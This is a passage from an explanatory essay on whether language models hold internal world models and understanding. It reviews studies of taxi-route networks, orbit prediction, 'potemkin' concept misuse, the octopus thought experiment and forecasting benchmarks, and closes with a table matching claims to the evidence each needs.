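"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" describes neural networks trained on taxi trips in Manhattan, written as sequences of directions. Each sequence gives a starting point and a destination, followed by moves such as north or southwest. The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street, but it was not included in the training data. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random wandering. The networks had between 89 million and 1.5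 billion parameters.

The networks did extremely well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their top predicted moves were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then applied a stricter test, which they call compression. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any legal continuation of one is also legal for the other, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. The true map scores 1. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, the one trained on altered street lengths 0.05, and the one trained on random wandering 0.50.

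The researchers also drew the street map that best fitted the third network's routes. It had streets that pointed in impossible directions and streets that would need bridges to pass over others. Random errors don't explain this. When they added errors at the same rate to routes from the real map, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

Detours showed that the problem has practical consequences. When the researchers replaced 1% of the first network's moves with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The network trained on random wandering still produced valid routes 74% of the time when they replaced three quarters of its moves.

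Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of that third network and found a good map after all. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy, from the activations at one layer, that the taxi was there. To test whether the network uses this information, they edited the activations to represent a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then made the move from there to the destination. It never made that move without the edit, and made it 8% of the time when they inserted a random intersection instead.

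Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the illegal moves to errors about the taxi's current position. The network represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activity. Late in a long ride, when the destination is still far away, the pattern for the true intersection becomes weak and the pattern for another intersection can override it. When the researchers strengthened the true pattern after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69.

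The edits are strong evidence that this network has a map, because they changed its behaviour as we would expect if it had one. The explanation of its mistakes is less complete. The researchers had to supply the true position, and the compression score was still well below 1. Their defence also covers only one of the three networks. In the other two, the same method reliably identified just 13% and 17% of intersections. One of those is the network that nearly always found the shortest route, so a network can do extremely well on a practical task with a very poor map.

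All three networks are small and learned only from directions. Large language models might be different, so Vafa and colleagues also gave eight of them, none newer than 2024, puzzles about seating three people in three chairs. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues, but its compression score was 0.21. It often accepted a further clue after one set of clues but rejected it after another set that allowed the same seating arrangements.

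### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked a similar question about physics. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999.

The researchers then gave the network some extra training to predict the force on a planet, and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to

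*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which distance plays no part.

A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so nobody could work out the force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the extra training. They also ran the same procedure on a very simple program that had the true masses, positions and velocities and copied the force from the most similar known cases. With that program, the search found Newton's law all five times.

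The network may still have had a model of orbits. Johannes Kepler had a model of the solar system when he worked out that planets move in ellipses, long before Newton explained why. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that networks can learn either kind of model, one that describes the shape of an orbit or one that explains it.

They blamed part of the original failure on how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn from scratch which tokens stood for neighbouring places, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added some noise during training. They then fitted linear probes to the activations:

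| What the network sees | *R*² for the shape of the ellipse | *R*² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| The last 100 positions | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| The last 2 positions | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The network given 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so anyone who judged by predictions alone would have preferred Kepler's model to Newton's. The task was easier than the original because every system had the same sun, so the pull on a planet depended only on its position. Liu and colleagues also did not edit the activations to test whether the network uses the force it represents. But their experiment shows that "an internal model of the subject" is ambiguous. A network's model can be good enough to extend a curve but useless for working out what would happen if the sun were heavier.

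Large language models were trained on many statements of Newton's law of gravitation, so the question is whether they apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave three models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, and asked for the force at the other 440. Most of the predictions were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, and the models weren't told that the numbers were forces. They may have failed to guess what the numbers represented, which a physics student might well fail to do too.

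### Defining a concept and then misusing it

Teachers usually assume that a student who defines a concept correctly can use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption is safe only for people, because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways, most of which exam questions catch. A model might misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, and so pass the exam without understanding it. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built for Catherine the Great.

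To look for it, they asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. They then had to use the concepts in three ways:

| Task | Reported failure rate after a correct definition |
|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 |
| Produce an example | 0.40 |
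| Edit an example so that it does or doesn't fit | 0.40 |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then correctly judged that its lines did not rhyme.

The models misclassified about 28% of examples. Guessing gets half of such yes-or-no questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1, which is how they got 0.55. A critical blog post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, mistakenly halves all three rates, although only the classification rate is doubled.

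The post's better objection is that the study has no human baseline, and students also memorise definitions they can't apply. The post's author still thinks people would probably fail less than 20–30% of the time. In response to such doubts, Mancoridis and colleagues print examples of failures that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. They also tried crediting a model with a concept only if it gave the definition and got several classifications right, but this made its further answers only slightly more reliable. Neither substitutes for testing people on the same tasks. Some of the answer key is also a matter of judgement, such as whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias.

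A further experiment had each model produce an example of a concept and then, in a new conversation, judge whether the example fit the concept. On a scale where guessing scores 1, the rate of self-contradiction was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 0.03 for o3-mini and 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1, which are reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 still misclassified about 24% of the examples in the main test, so its answers were mostly consistent but often wrong.

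All these models are now old, but newer ones still have the problem to some extent. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could recognize false definitions of technical terms. Every model missed the error in 69 of the false definitions. In another 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected. For example, a standby component takes over when the primary one fails, but the false definition left out the words about the primary one. The reasoning models probably filled in the missing words from what they had learned, as an expert reading a careless sentence would, so this mistake is poor evidence that they don't know what a standby component is. More worryingly, in some cases a model mentioned the error in its reasoning and accepted the definition anyway.

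### Whether text alone can give words a meaning

Suppose a language model does contain a good internal model of some subject. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text still can't learn what words mean. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can cut the cable and reply in place of one islander. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

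Bender and Koller define the meaning of a sentence as the link between its words and what a speaker wants to get across, which is usually about something outside language. Because a text contains only the words, they concluded that nobody could learn this link from any amount of text.

The story combines two claims. The first is a prediction that a system trained on text will fail when somebody needs help with an unfamiliar situation. GPT-2, the best-known model at the time, did give useless replies to the message about the bear. Current models handle such questions easily, partly because, unlike the octopus, they have read a great deal about bears. The second claim is that a text-trained system's words mean nothing however good its answers are, so no test result can count against it.

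In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen dispute the view that a language model's words can't refer to things in the world. They build on the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who argued that what a word refers to depends partly on its history. Someone who knows only that Richard Feynman was a physicist can still ask a question about him by using his name. She learned the name from other people, who learned it from others, in a chain that leads back to people who knew him. The text that language models learn from has such a history too. People wrote "Budapest" to talk about Budapest, and when a model produces the word, it may refer to the city for the same reason.

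Mandelkern and Linzen are cautious about the last step because a speaker may have to belong to a community of speakers, for example by intending to use a word as the others do, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. But they make a good case that never having seen Budapest is not in itself an obstacle.

Referring to something requires much less than understanding it. If someone hears the word "gluon" for the first time and asks what a gluon is, she has referred to gluons without understanding anything about them. So the reply that models can refer to things removes an objection to the claim that they understand, but it gives that claim little support.

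Other critics grant models some knowledge but not understanding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Yildirim and Paul credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that allow useful predictions without the grounded concepts people have. Goddu and colleagues also deny that models have genuine beliefs. These writers could accept every score in the studies above, because they disagree with the optimists mainly about what understanding requires.

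Many of them could also accept the fourth premise, because it makes an internal model only part of understanding. A weather-forecasting program contains a detailed model of the atmosphere, but hardly anyone thinks it understands the weather. So even if all four premises are true, the argument from success shows only that a language model has one of the things that understanding requires.

### What a failure shows

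A bad answer doesn't prove a lack of knowledge either, because it can have other causes. GPT-3 rejected Hofstadter's absurd questions once a prompt allowed it to, and people who can draw a map of the world may fail when asked for coordinates. In the taxi experiment, the network had a map even though its illegal moves suggested otherwise.

People's reasoning also depends on presentation. In the psychologist Peter Wason's test, people have to choose which of four cards to turn over to check an "if … then" rule. Very few choose correctly when the cards show letters and numbers. Most choose correctly when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over the legal age, although the logic is the same. Few would conclude from the poor results on the first version that people don't understand "if".

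However, if a model's defenders can blame any failure on the prompt, no result could ever count against their claims. They should have to produce a prompt that works without containing the answer, and that also works on new questions. The prompt that improved GPT-3's answers only partly meets this standard, because it included a warning that some of the questions would be nonsense. Strengthening the taxi network's true position does not meet it at all, because the researchers supplied information that the network had lost.

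A failure is stronger evidence against understanding if it persists through several wordings, worked examples and extra reasoning, and if people who know the subject don't make the same mistake. By that standard, the misused concepts are stronger evidence than GPT-3's answers about Egypt and the Golden Gate Bridge, though a human baseline would strengthen that evidence.

Hofstadter stopped arguing from such failures within about a year. In a mid-2023 interview, he said that with systems like GPT-4 it felt as if something was there that deserved the word "I". He had once thought anything remotely like a human mind was hundreds of years away. Computers had since beaten the best players at chess and Go, translated well and written poetry, and he described watching his core beliefs collapse as traumatic. He was particularly surprised that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals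 travel in only one direction. He still thought the models made too many mistakes to be more intelligent than people, but he expected that to change very soon, and the prospect terrified him.

He changed his mind after a long run of surprises, many of them in games and translation, rather than after a new test of understanding. His change of mind is therefore not itself evidence that language models understand anything. But it shows how quickly a list of failures can go out of date, since most of GPT-3's mistakes disappeared with a better prompt or a newer model.

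### Whether correct forecasts rest on good reasons

A correct answer can also rest on bad reasons. Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDREASONER*, tried to measure how often this happens in forecasting. They collected 345 settled questions for backtesting and built a search tool that hides every article published after the forecast date. In some runs, the models also had to diagram the events they predicted would cause the outcome.

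After each question was settled, an AI program gathered later articles and reconstructed the events that led to the result. Chi and colleagues compared the forecast with this reconstruction using two scores. The first is the share of the model's sources that also appear in the reconstruction. The second is the share of the five most important events that appear in the model's diagram with a date no more than a week off.

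Six models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, made forecasts on 120 of the questions. Excluding each model's forecasts on questions that opened before its training cutoff left 525 forecasts in each setting.

| Setting | Forecasts that were correct | Relevant sources (correct / incorrect forecasts) | Key events found (correct / incorrect forecasts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram, no search | 57% | – | 5.1% / 4.7% |
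| Search, no diagram | 69% | 63.7% / 61.5% | – |
| Search and diagram | 64% | 62.6% / 48.0% | 10.8% / 8.0% |

In the first two settings, the correct forecasts were hardly better supported than the incorrect ones. With both search and a diagram, the correct forecasts were based on clearly more relevant sources but still covered few of the key events. A correct forecast is therefore only a weak sign of good reasons. For one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the incorrect forecasts were sometimes based on more relevant sources than the correct ones.

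The low figures for key events probably make the models' reasoning look worse than it was. Some of those events happened after the forecast date, and nobody could be expected to foresee them. A forecaster who reasons that most bills of a certain kind fail may also be right for a good reason and find none of the events. The reconstructions are imperfect too, since human checkers accepted only 68% of a sample of 492 events and rejected 23% as invented, wrongly dated or inconsistent with their source. And a diagram may not show how a model reached its answer. Asking for one lowered accuracy from 69% to 64%, which suggests that the diagram was at best a poor guide to the forecast.

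Some correct answers also seem to have come from memory, so they are not evidence of understanding. Without search, GPT-5.4 was right on 69% of all 120 questions but on only 53% of those that opened after its training cutoff. Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to memorised facts, which most likely explain much of it, though the later questions may also have been harder.

### Which evidence supports which claim

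People who disagree about whether a model "understands" are often making different claims about it. These need different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right on this set of questions | Its score, a checked answer key, a baseline and a margin of error | A few impressive answers |
| Its answers track this domain | A random sample from a defined list, or questions that nobody had answered at the training cutoff, plus altered cases on which known shortcuts fail | A high score on questions that somebody picked |
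| It has an internal model of the domain | Coherent answers on new tasks such as detours, and edits to the activations that change its answers as the internal model predicts | Accurate predictions, or a probe that finds the right information |
| It understands the domain | Evidence of an internal model that it uses correctly in many different tasks, plus an argument about what else understanding requires | Any test score by itself |
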